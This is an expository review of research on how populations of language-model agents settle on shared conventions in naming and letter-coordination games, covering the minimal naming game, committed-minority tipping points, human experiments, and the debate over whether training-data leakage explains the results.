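# Shared conventions, collective bias and minority influence in populations of language models

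## Conventions and populations of language-model agents

A group of language models that interact only in pairs can settle on a shared way of naming things or acting without a leader or an instruction to agree. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly drew two models at random from 24 copies of the same model. Each of the two picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they differed. Each copy's prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a group. Eventually all 24 copies used the same letter.

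Three questions arise about any population of language-model agents: whether its members come to share a choice, which option they settle on, and how many members that never change their choice it takes to overturn it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) lists finance, defence, energy and social media among the fields in which groups of language models already carry out tasks. Yet developers build and test AI systems in isolation, a practice that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticises. A safety test of one model does not show what many copies will do together.

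### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis began *Convention* (1969) with coordination problems, in which two or more people must each choose among several actions and each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. One of his examples came from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the local telephone system cut off every call after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to call back while the other waited, because if both called they both got a busy signal. Residents fell into the habit that the original caller rang back. The reverse would have worked almost as well, and so would a rule that the older person should call, but once people expected the original caller to ring back, nobody had a reason to do otherwise.

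*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's definition of convention as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Under this definition, a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if almost everyone conforms to it, almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform, and their preferences over the possible outcomes roughly agree. Almost everyone must also want any one more person to conform, given that almost everyone does. There must be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would have wanted to follow on the same terms had it been the established one. Finally, all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

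The economist Peyton Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, compressed the idea. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no one could do better by changing only his own. A convention, for Young, is an equilibrium that everyone expects in a situation that has more than one. The letter game has this structure. With two letters, Q and M, and the points that Flint Ashery and colleagues used, the payoffs are:

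| | Partner picks Q | Partner picks M |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks Q | +100 each | −50 each |
| Agent picks M | −50 each | +100 each |

Matching on Q and matching on M are both equilibria, and both earn the same points. Agreeing on any letter is much better than picking at random. Two agents that pick uniformly from ten letters match one time in ten and average minus 35 points each, while agents that share a letter get 100 every time.

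A population of language models does not meet Lewis's full definition of a convention, which requires common knowledge, because agents can hardly have common knowledge about a group that their prompts never mention. Philosophers have also criticised this requirement for human conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) names Ken Binmore and Richard Moore among the critics, and Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, take no position on the requirement when they set out the conditions that any convention must meet. Without it, a convention is one of several equally workable behaviours that a group shares because each member expects the others to follow it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, use the word in much this sense. An agent "expects" its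 partner to pick M only in the sense that a record full of M makes the model more likely to output M.

A norm involves more than a convention, and on some accounts it is a different kind of thing. Southwood and Eriksson define a norm as a rule that a group accepts as a requirement, so that members criticise one another for breaking it and regard the criticism as legitimate. They argue that norms make people accountable to one another, whereas conventions help them coordinate. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Cristina Bicchieri (2014) considers who is worse off when someone breaks the rule. If a visitor bows in a country where everyone shakes hands, only the visitor loses by the awkwardness, so the others have no reason to punish it. If some members of a group don't pay their dues, those who do pay have to make up the shortfall, which gives them a reason to punish the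 breach.

Not everyone separates conventions from norms so firmly. Lewis held that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who departs from one acts against other people's preferences as well as his own. Margaret Gilbert replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a tendency to acquire normative force does not make that force part of what a convention is. Others use the terms more loosely. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, defines social norms in nearly the same words he used for conventions in 1996, and Flint Ashery and colleagues write of "norm change" when a group of models switches letters. "Convention" is the better word for the letter game, because no rule requires any particular letter and, although the partner loses 50 points in a mismatch, the agents have no way to reproach, avoid or punish the one that caused it.

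### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An agent is such a model plus some record of its past interactions. A program prompts the model repeatedly, and the model produces one choice or message each time. Only the prompt changes between calls, while the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

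In each interaction, the program draws two agents and writes a prompt for each. The prompt contains the rules, the points at stake, the list of permitted words (the name pool, of size W) and the agent's memory of its last H interactions. For each of these, the memory records the word the agent chose, the word its partner chose, whether they matched, and the score. Flint Ashery and colleagues mostly set W to 10 and H to 5. They used letters as the words and shuffled the list for every prompt so that its order could not favour any letter. Each model returns a letter followed by a reason; the researchers asked for the letter first so that the wording of the reason could not sway the choice. The program then compares the two letters, adds the outcome to both agents' records and drops the oldest entry from any record longer than H.

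Copies of one model would have little to coordinate about if identical prompts always produced identical choices. What prevents this is temperature, a setting T that controls how much chance enters the output. The model gives each candidate k a score z_k, and the program picks k with probability

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

As T approaches zero, the model always picks the candidate with the highest score. Flint Ashery and colleagues kept T above zero to mimic models in real use, so two copies with empty memories can return different letters by chance.

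From then on the copies diverge. Suppose one copy picks Q, meets a partner that picked M, and loses 50 points, while another picks M, meets a partner that also picked M, and gains 100. Their next prompts contain different records, so the same model computes different probabilities from them. With two letters, each interaction can turn out four ways, so a full memory of five interactions can take 4⁵, or 1,024, forms. With ten letters, it can take 100⁵, or ten billion.

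Language models can adjust their output to examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The examples usually come from a fixed outside source. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) points out that in a population they are randomly sampled outputs of other agents, so one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next. Tanaka calls this mutual in-context learning. It explains how identical copies can come to differ, and also how they can agree again, because once every memory contains only M, all the copies are working from the same record.

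### Decentralised interaction

The letter game is decentralised, meaning that no agent leads the others, none sees a tally of what the group is doing, and points depend only on whether two agents match, with no bonus for agreement across the population. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues reserve the word "emergence", in the strict sense, for agreement that arises under such conditions. They distinguish this from experiments that explicitly reward unanimity or show participants the state of the whole group.

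The prompt does not even indicate that partners change. It labels every partner Player 2 and describes a game of 100 rounds, so five meetings with five different agents look the same as five meetings with one. When Flint Ashery and colleagues showed the prompt to several models and asked whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, they always answered that it was a single player.

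Success within pairs can hinder agreement across the population. If 24 agents formed twelve pairs and each pair settled on a matching letter, the population could split among all ten letters. Every agent would then have a record of success, but most would start to fail when they met new partners. In a well-mixed population, any agent may meet any other, so each of the 24 agents has a 1 in 23 chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row.

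Researchers track time in such a population by counting population rounds. In a population of N agents, one round is N pairwise interactions, so each agent takes part in two per round on average, though by chance some take part in none.

### Bias and critical mass

Individual bias is an agent's preference for one option before it has interacted with anyone. Researchers measure it by giving a model an empty memory, collecting its first choice thousands of times, and testing whether the frequencies differ from an even split. Collective bias is a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than others, where that tendency arises from interaction and cannot be inferred from individual bias. Researchers measure it by running the whole population many times, with empty memories at the start of each run, and counting how often each option wins.

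A single run is not evidence of either, because even perfectly neutral agents that reach agreement have to agree on something. Tanaka compares the outcome to a lottery. Flint Ashery and colleagues used 40 runs with two letters. Over that many runs, a fair lottery would produce a split more lopsided than 26 to 14 less than 5% of the time.

The test for individual bias examines only agents with an empty memory. With two letters and a memory length of 5, an agent can be in any of 1,365 memory states, counting the incomplete ones. Even if the model chooses both letters equally often when its memory is empty, the test doesn't show how it responds in the other 1,364 states.

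When a population can settle on either of two options, researchers call the one it reaches more often from an empty start the strong convention and the other the weak convention. The payoffs favor neither option, so a difference in how often they win seems to conflict with the idea that conventions are arbitrary. One way to resolve this is to treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman the view that arbitrariness depends on how likely a solution is to emerge and, once it has, to persist.

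Experiments with a committed minority measure how well a convention persists when some agents always produce a different option, whatever the others do. The experimenter starts with a population in full agreement on one option, every memory filled with successful matches on it, and then introduces agents committed to another. The critical mass, or tipping point, is the smallest committed share of the population that overturns the established convention. Bicchieri notes that a lone deviant causes the followers of a convention almost no loss, while enough deviants can make the loss noticeable. For language-model agents, the loss appears in the prompt as mismatches in the agent's memory. At a committed share of 10 per cent, roughly 41 per cent of the ordinary agents will have met at least one committed agent in their last five interactions.

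Studies differ on when a convention counts as overturned. Flint Ashery and colleagues require that, after the committed agents arrive, 95 per cent of the last 3N interactions have succeeded, and for most of their models this had to happen within 30 population rounds. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead uses 200 runs at each committed share and takes the smallest share at which the estimated probability of a switch reaches one half. Two studies could therefore report different critical masses for agents that behave identically. Small populations also make the measurement less precise, because an experiment with 24 agents can only vary the committed share in steps of about 4 per cent.

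## Mathematical models and human experiments on forming and overturning conventions

The letter game that Flint Ashery and colleagues gave to language models is a version of the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels devised in 1995 to study how a population might build a vocabulary without central control. In Steels's version, according to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), agents invent their own words for the objects around them and align their vocabularies over many conversations. In 2006 Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced the game to one object and rules simple enough to follow by hand. Their agents keep no record of which words have worked and never compare words. If such agents can agree on a word, then intelligence isn't needed to explain agreement in a population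 of language models.

### The minimal naming game

Each of the N agents has an inventory, a list of the words it currently holds for the object. All inventories start empty, and the following steps repeat.

1. The program draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener.
2. The speaker picks a word at random from its inventory, or invents a new one if the inventory is empty, and sends it to the listener.
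3. If the listener already holds that word, the game is a success, and both agents delete every other word they hold.
4. If the listener does not hold the word, the game is a failure, and the listener adds the word to its inventory.

Here is one possible run with four agents. The last four columns give the inventories after each game.

| Game | Speaker, listener | Word | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
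|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | fep | failure | fep | fep | – | – |
| 2 | 3, 4 | mot | failure | fep | fep | mot | mot |
| 3 | 2, 3 | fep | failure | fep | fep | mot, fep | mot |
| 4 | 3, 4 | fep | failure | fep | fep | mot, fep | mot, fep |
| 5 | 4, 1 | fep | success | fep | fep | mot, fep | fep |
| 6 | 1, 3 | fep | success | fep | fep | fep | fep |

After game 6 no agent holds any word but "fep", and no further game can change that. The turning point was game 4, where agent 3 held both words and happened to pick "fep". Had it picked "mot", agent 4 would have known the word, and both would have deleted their other words, leaving the population split two against two. The rules treat all words alike, but the population ends up with only one, determined by chance. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. Over many runs, no word should win more often than another. Flint Ashery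 and colleagues expected the same of language models, but found that some words won more often than others.

Baronchelli and colleagues prove that the agents always agree eventually. Suppose one agent is the speaker in 2(N − 1) consecutive games, meets each of the others twice, and uses the same word throughout. The first meeting ensures that the listener has the word, and the second removes any others. With four agents, this sequence takes six games and is improbable but possible. If its probability is ε, the probability that the population is still divided after k runs of 2(N − 1) games is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

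The proof is no help in estimating how long agreement takes. In simulations the number of games grew as N^(3/2), and Baronchelli and colleagues explain the exponent with a rough calculation. In the first N games or so, most pairs have no word in common, and the population accumulates up to about N/2 different words. Inventories grow until successes delete words as fast as failures add them. Suppose that at this peak the average inventory holds cN^α words, where c is a constant and α is the unknown. The listener then holds the speaker's word with probability of about q = cN^α / (N/2). A failure adds one word and a success removes about 2cN^α, so the two balance when

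1 − q = q · 2cN^α.

For large N, q is small, so the left side is close to 1, while the right side equals 4c²N^(2α−1). The two sides can stay equal as N grows only if α = 1/2. So at the peak, each agent holds on the order of √N words, and q is on the order of 1/√N. Before the peak, the success rate after t games is about 3t/N², which reaches the order of 1/√N when t is on the order of N^(3/2).

This calculation helps explain the simulated exponent but does not prove it, because it assumes the inventories are independent of one another, and they aren't. Large populations agree surprisingly fast. A population 100 times larger needs 1,000 times as many games in total, but only ten times as many per agent. The final switch from disorder to agreement also becomes more abrupt as the population grows, because it takes on the order of N^(5/4) games, a shrinking share of the total.

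*The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) compares the naming game with the Moran process, a much slower route to agreement in which one agent simply copies another's choice. In the Moran process, a word used by i of the N agents wins with probability i/N, and agreement takes a number of interactions per agent proportional to N, rather than √N as in the naming game. The naming game is faster because a word's lead tends to grow, so in a large population whichever word is ahead wins. Suppose there are only two words, A and B, and an agent that holds only A meets one that holds both. If the A-only agent speaks, both end up with only A. If the mixed agent speaks, this happens half the time. The meeting therefore strengthens A with probability 3/4, and such meetings become more frequent as the number of A-only agents grows.

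### How a committed minority wins

A majority that always wins would seem to leave no room for minorities, but the result holds only if every agent follows the rules. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, started the two-word game with every ordinary agent holding only B and added a share p of agents committed to A. Write n_A, n_B and n_AB for the shares of the population that are ordinary agents holding only A, only B, or both, so that n_AB = 1 − p − n_A − n_B. In a very large well-mixed population, where chance fluctuations average out, these shares change over time according to

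dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_A + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B,

where one unit of time is one population round.

Each term corresponds to one kind of meeting. When an A-only and a B-only agent meet, the listener adds the other's word and becomes mixed, so each camp loses members at the rate n_A n_B. When two mixed agents meet, both keep only the word the speaker picked, so each camp gains one member on average. The terms n_AB n_A and n_AB n_B describe how each camp draws in the mixed agents it meets. The terms with p describe meetings with committed agents, all of whom hold A. A committed speaker turns a B-only listener into a mixed agent, which gives the term −p n_B. A mixed agent that meets a committed one becomes A-only every time it listens and half the time it speaks, which gives the coefficient 3/2.

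To find where the population can come to rest, set both equations to zero. Let z be the share of agents that hold B at all, whether alone or with A. The algebra then gives n_B = z², and z must satisfy

z · [z³ − (2 − p/2) z + 1 + p/2] = 0.

One solution is z = 0, where B has disappeared and everyone uses A. This state is stable for any value of p. The other solutions come from the bracket. With no committed agents, they are z = 1, where everyone agrees on B, and z ≈ 0.62, where the population is evenly balanced. In the balanced state, about 38 per cent hold only A and 38 per cent hold only B. This state is unstable, and even a tiny change in the balance leads the population to agree on one word or the other.

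Committed agents move the unstable solution closer to the old convention. At p = 5 per cent, the bracket has a stable solution with 89 per cent of the population holding only B and an unstable one with 45 per cent doing so. The committed agents keep turning some B-only agents into mixed ones, and the majority keeps turning them back. As p rises, the two solutions approach each other, and they merge at p = 0.0979, with 65 per cent still holding only B. Above that value the bracket has no usable solution, so agreement on A is the only steady state.

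This is where the figure of 10 per cent comes from. The old convention, B, disappears suddenly as the minority grows. With p just under the threshold, nearly two thirds of the population still hold only B, but a slightly larger minority removes it altogether. The convention's popularity therefore gives little warning of its collapse.

In a finite population, the committed agents eventually win even below the threshold, but slowly. They never change their word, and once everyone else holds only A the population cannot change back, so a long enough run of luck will eventually convert everyone. Xie and colleagues found that the average time this takes grows exponentially with N below the threshold but only logarithmically above it. Below the threshold, a takeover would in practice never happen among a million agents, but among two dozen it is a real possibility. This contrast does not depend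 on the exact rules. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable parameters to the two-word game and found a threshold with the same exponential and logarithmic times on either side.

### Why other models give thresholds of up to 40 per cent

The agents in Xie and colleagues' model are easily swayed. An agent that has heard B a thousand times and A once holds both words and is equally likely to say either. In the simulations in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), each agent instead remembers the last H words it heard and says the one it heard most often, which is the word most likely to match its next partner's.

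The threshold then depends heavily on H. If 20 per cent of a population are committed to a new word and everyone else still uses the old one, an agent that remembers four words has about a 2.7 per cent chance of having heard the new one at least three times. For an agent that remembers twelve, the chance that the new word makes up a majority is about 0.4 per cent. Short memories produce more of these accidental majorities, and every agent that switches because of one then says the new word, which makes further switches more likely. Most of the thresholds below come from the simulations in Centola, Becker and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018).

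| How ordinary agents choose | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| At random from the one or two words they hold (Xie and colleagues) | 9.8% |
| The word heard most often in the last 4 | just over 10% |
| The word heard most often in the last 12 | 24.2% |
| The word heard most often in the last 100 | 40% |
| As with 12, but a match on the new word pays double | under 10% |

The last row drops the assumption that both options are equally good. Suppose a match on the old word earns one point and a match on the new word earns two. An agent that heard the old word in 60 per cent of its recent interactions and the new one in 40 per cent expects 0.6 points from the old word and 0.8 from the new, so it switches even though the new word is still less common. If the agents instead prefer the old word by a factor of two, a committed minority can still win, but it has to be larger. In the letter game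 every match is worth the same, yet Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a minority's chances depended on which letter the population already used.

The threshold also depends on other assumptions. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, reducing each agent to ten possible partners lowered it slightly, though it stayed above 20 per cent. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes a version of the naming game in which contact with opponents weakens agents' commitment. The weaker that commitment is at the start, the more committed agents it takes to prevail. Baronchelli reports thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent for naming games in which agents differ in commitment.

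The threshold can be much lower when the committed agents talk more than everyone else. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that a minority of highly communicative activists could convert the population even if it was ten times smaller than a minority drawn at random. A population split into partisan communities was harder to convert. The threshold therefore varies with how ordinary members weigh what they hear, how much they hear from the minority, and who can reach whom, so it has to be measured for each population, whether of people or of language models.

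### People agreeing on a name

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran the naming game with people they recruited on the web. In each round, paired players saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. Both players earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though no player's balance could fall below zero. Each player then saw the name their partner had typed and began another round with the same face. Players did not know how large the group was or which players they had been paired with, and they earned no bonus for group-wide agreement.

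The researchers varied who could meet whom. In the well-mixed groups any player could meet any other, while in the sparse groups each player had only four possible partners, either the nearest players in a fixed arrangement or a random selection.

The sparse groups of 24 started better than the well-mixed ones because people met the same partners repeatedly. In some sparse groups, half of all pairs were matching by round 4. Progress then stalled because neighbourhoods had settled on different names, and players on the borders between them kept failing to match. After 25 rounds the match rate had not passed 75 per cent, and the most popular name covered about a third of a group on average. In well-mixed groups, hardly anyone met the same partner twice, which made early rounds go badly but also prevented local conventions from forming. One name passed 60 per cent of the group by round 12, and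 everyone was using it by round 22 at the latest.

Groups of 48 behaved the same way. A single well-mixed group of 96 also agreed, in about the same number of rounds as the groups of 24. Under the naming game's scaling law, four times as many people should need roughly twice as many interactions each, but one group of 96 is too little evidence to say whether people depart from the law.

A group might agree on "Mary" only because it is a popular name that everyone thinks of first. Centola and Baronchelli tested for this by giving some groups a list of ten names, shuffled for each player, and the results did not change. In the groups that could type anything, players came up with more different names than there were players, which is also evidence against an obvious favourite.

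The sparse groups may have failed to agree only because the games ended after about 30 rounds. In simulations of the naming game, agents in a random network with four partners each do reach agreement if the simulation runs long enough. The experiment therefore shows that sparse contact delays a common name among people, but not whether it prevents one.

The players evidently did not need to know about the wider group to form a convention. In a survey after the game, everyone who responded from the well-mixed groups could name the convention, though none of them knew how many people were using it. More information may even slow the process. In Mohan and Biro's *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026), pairs of people had to coordinate on colours, and those with more information about the task or their partner's screen took longer to form a convention.

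### People overturning a name

Three years after the first face-naming experiment, Centola and colleagues used almost the same game to test for a critical mass. They divided 194 people into ten well-mixed groups of 20 to 30. A match now earned 10 cents and a mismatch cost 10. Once all but at most two people in a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the researchers all began entering one alternative name and kept to it until the end. The other players could not tell who the confederates were.

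The researchers estimated from people's choices in the 2015 experiment that a player acts as if remembering about the last twelve names. With that memory length, the simulated threshold is roughly a quarter. To test this prediction, they ran the groups in five pairs, each with one group whose committed share was below 25 per cent and one whose share was at or above it.

| | Below 25% committed | 25% or more committed |
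|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 5 |
| Groups in which most other players adopted the new name | 0 | 5 |
| Final use of the new name among other players | 6% on average | 72 to 100% |

The largest minority that failed to overturn the convention made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed. Players in the groups with small minorities occasionally tried the new name but went back to the old one.

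These results count against the 10 per cent threshold, at least for people in this game. All the failed minorities were larger than 15 per cent, so under the rules of Xie and colleagues they should have won quickly. The model in which agents count what they have heard does better. With a memory of 9 to 13 names, it correctly predicts about 80 per cent of individual choices. The researchers set its one parameter by how well it predicted those choices, not by which groups tipped.

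The exact value of 25 per cent is less certain. The experiment had only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. Even in simulations, the outcome after about 45 rounds, roughly the length of the games, is uncertain for minorities anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value, pointing out that their players had a financial incentive to match and no emotional attachment to the name they started with.

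### What moves or blocks a change

Later experiments gave participants their own reasons to keep or abandon a convention. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) let the preferences of whole experimental societies shift gradually until the established behaviour no longer suited them. Each member had to weigh the benefit of deviating against the loss from differing from the others. The researchers predicted the outcome with a threshold model, which assumes that a person's willingness to deviate depends on how many others already have, as they explain in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* (VoxEU).

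In such models, one person can change the outcome for the whole group. In a group of ten, say the first person will deviate unprompted, the second once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up deviating. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first deviates. Two groups with almost identical members can therefore end in opposite states, and one could not tell from their average attitudes which group is about to change.

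The model of Andreoni and colleagues correctly predicted whether change would come in 96 per cent of the societies. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than others did. When members chose the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high and stayed stuck in behaviour that was bad for them. The pressure for change arose among the members, as did the main obstacle to it, whereas Centola and colleagues introduced the pressure from outside.

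In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues studied attachment to the options themselves. Around the 2020 US elections, they had groups play a coordination game. Each group was entirely Republican or entirely Democratic, according to Ehret's conference abstract *Group identities make fragile tipping points*. After a group had settled on one choice, the researchers changed the payoffs of only a random half of its members to strongly favour the opposite choice. The two options had neutral labels for some groups and partisan political images for others, but the images did not affect what anyone earned.

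Changing only the labels produced what *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* (2022) describes as "extreme differences" between the groups, and the partisan images undermined the switch that the new payoffs were meant to cause. Half of each group received the new incentives, twice the share that had been enough in the face-naming game. However, people with new incentives are not a committed minority, since they can still go along with the rest. A model based only on payoffs and how often each option occurs cannot explain the result, because the labels changed neither the payoffs nor the structure of the game.

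### Estimates from outside the laboratory

A proof about the naming game shows that simple rules are enough for a population to reach agreement, or for a minority to overturn it, but doesn't show that any real population follows those rules. Human experiments provide some of that evidence, but only for small groups playing for small sums for an hour or less. Observations of real societies should provide the rest, but their estimates of the critical mass differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite figures of 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and as little as 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes.

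Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. Calculating a committed share requires deciding who belongs to the population and who counts as committed. The experimenters settled both by design, but for a language or a country they are matters of judgement. Xie and colleagues mention that the American civil-rights movement began shortly after African Americans came to exceed 10 per cent of the population. That figure is a share of residents, not the share of people of any background who would have kept to their position regardless of what others did.

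Observers also cannot vary the size of a minority while holding everything else constant, which is why Centola and colleagues ran an experiment. Minorities that failed are less likely to leave a record than those that succeeded, which biases the estimates downwards.

Real minorities rarely consist of average members. Baronchelli describes a study of how Twitter users came to mark a repeated message with "RT" or "via" when many other markers were in circulation. Active and well-connected users were the first to adopt both. In the simulations of Mistry and colleagues, unusually talkative activists needed only about a tenth of the usual numbers to overturn a convention. A field estimate far below 10 per cent can therefore be correct without contradicting the 25 per cent that Centola and colleagues found in face-naming games, where players were anonymous and had an equal say.

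## Experiments on whether language models settle on a shared word

In May 2025, *Science Advances* published the first large test of whether language models form conventions as people do, a letter game by Flint Ashery and colleagues. The prompt contains no instructions on how a model should use its record of past interactions when it picks the next letter.

### The letter game with four models

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are old by the standards of late 2026. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but none of the models reasoned before choosing, and a six-token limit left almost no room to give a reason afterwards.

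The prompt stated that each player wants to maximise their own points and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. The model therefore advised Player 1, and the program always followed its advice. Models often treated the partner as an opponent and sometimes gave up points to lower the partner's total. To check comprehension, the researchers replayed games and asked the models about the rules, the order of past moves and the points. Accuracy was nearly always above 80 per cent. The exception was Llama 2, which had trouble counting how often it had played a letter.

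In the early interactions, few pairs chose the same letter, and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter became more common and quickly displaced the rest. Populations of the three newer models shared a letter by population round 15, when the average agent had played 30 times, while Llama 2 took longer. The researchers ran most conditions 40 times, though with ten letters they report the winning letter for only 27 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 of Llama 2. The share of matching pairs rose along a curve similar to that in a simulation of the minimal naming game limited to ten words. But many different rules would produce such a curve, so the similarity does not show that the models follow the naming game's rules.

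The researchers also varied the population size and the list of letters, but only with Llama 3. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds as smaller ones. Populations also agreed when the list grew to all 26 letters, but this was an easy test because the list then included A, which Llama 3 picks far more often than any other letter before any interaction. The populations consistently settled on A. Random six-character strings were a harder test because the researchers used only strings among which the model showed no initial preference. Llama 3 populations still agreed, including when the prompt presented the game as bullet points or as a narrative.

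### Whether the code or the training data explains the agreement

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that anything emerged in these experiments. They point to a line in the published code that deletes all other words after a match, following the naming game's rule, and argue that a model's later choice of the surviving word is therefore trivial.

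In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defend deletion after a match as a standard part of the naming game. A stronger answer is that the prompt, as they describe it, always lists every permitted letter, so a match removes none of the model's options. In the game with two letters, when a mismatch followed a match, Llama 3.1 dropped the letter that had matched and switched to its partner's letter in 84 to 94 per cent of cases. Deletion after a match can't explain how agents that behave like this come to agree.

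Barrie and Törnberg's more serious objection is data leakage, where a model's training data already contain the test material. Research on coordination games is probably in the training data of every large model, so a model might recognise the set-up and reproduce the published result. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the letter game and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. They questioned each model ten times, used GPT-4.1 to classify the answers and checked its classifications by hand.

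Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less able to predict how the game would converge, though many did. GPT-4.1 described a repeated coordination game of the kind researchers use to study conventions, but did not identify it as the naming game. The 14 models included Llama 3 and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama 2 or Llama 3.1.

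Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models treated the opponent as a single player and so described a different game. Even GPT-4.1's account of "global" convergence described two players who find a common choice and stay with it. That strategy works for a pair, but a population whose agents all kept the first letter that succeeded would stay split among several letters.

A more flexible rule, in which every agent repeats its letter after a match and takes its partner's letter after a mismatch, would also fail to produce agreement. Two mismatched agents would swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter would never change. Llama 3.1 followed this rule almost exactly after its first interaction, repeating a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time and adopting its partner's letter after 97.3 per cent of failures. Agreement therefore depends on how models respond to longer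 records of past interactions, or on occasional departures from the rule.

The reply also cites an experiment in which Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations of Llama 3.1 agents with every memory full of successful matches on Q. The populations switched to M, even though there were no committed agents to push them. Agents following the textbook advice would have stayed with Q and earned 100 points every time. This is good evidence that Llama 3.1 was not carrying out a remembered strategy, but it doesn't show that training was irrelevant, since the tendency to switch to M presumably came from training as well.

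Barrie and Törnberg show that many models can describe the game when asked. This weakens any claim that the models worked out for themselves that matching and repeating are good strategies. It does not show that models use this knowledge when they only have to pick a letter, and Barrie and Törnberg's opening question invites the models to look for an analogy. Flint Ashery and colleagues show that the pairwise strategy the models describe would not produce agreement across a population. Neither group tested whether models play differently when they cannot recognise the game. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words would help, because the structure of the game would still be visible. They would prefer an entirely new game, but admit that it would be hard to invent one of research interest.

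Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage can spoil other experiments. In their informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing, most models cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this by changing the payoffs so that a player who refused an offer received 40 points out of 100. Only one of twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) refused offers up to the level that the new payoffs required. Qwen3-32B began to refuse offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was near a third of the sum, the level below which people tend to refuse. A game with a famous human result is therefore a poor choice for testing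 what models do independently of that result. The letter game is less prone to leakage because no earlier result indicates which letter a group should choose.

Bin Tareaf also repeated the naming game, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Populations of ten of the twelve models agreed in at least 90 per cent of runs, while those of Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B (a much smaller model than the Llama 3.1 in the letter game) never agreed. Every agent saw the names in the same order in these runs. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, seven of eight models still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long. Part of the delay may have come from another change in the shuffled version, which replaced unreadable answers with a random name instead of the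 first name on the list.

Bin Tareaf concludes that agents agree mainly because they favour the same names from the start, and that they negotiate only when something disturbs this shared preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters for every prompt, so a common list order cannot explain their results, although a common preference for certain letters could have sped up agreement. Small changes to the prompt also affected agreement. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, agreed in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described each agent's persona and in none when a table gave the same description. Llama 3.1 8B went from never agreeing to always agreeing when the prompt gave it a self-interested persona. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can form conventions or generally will.

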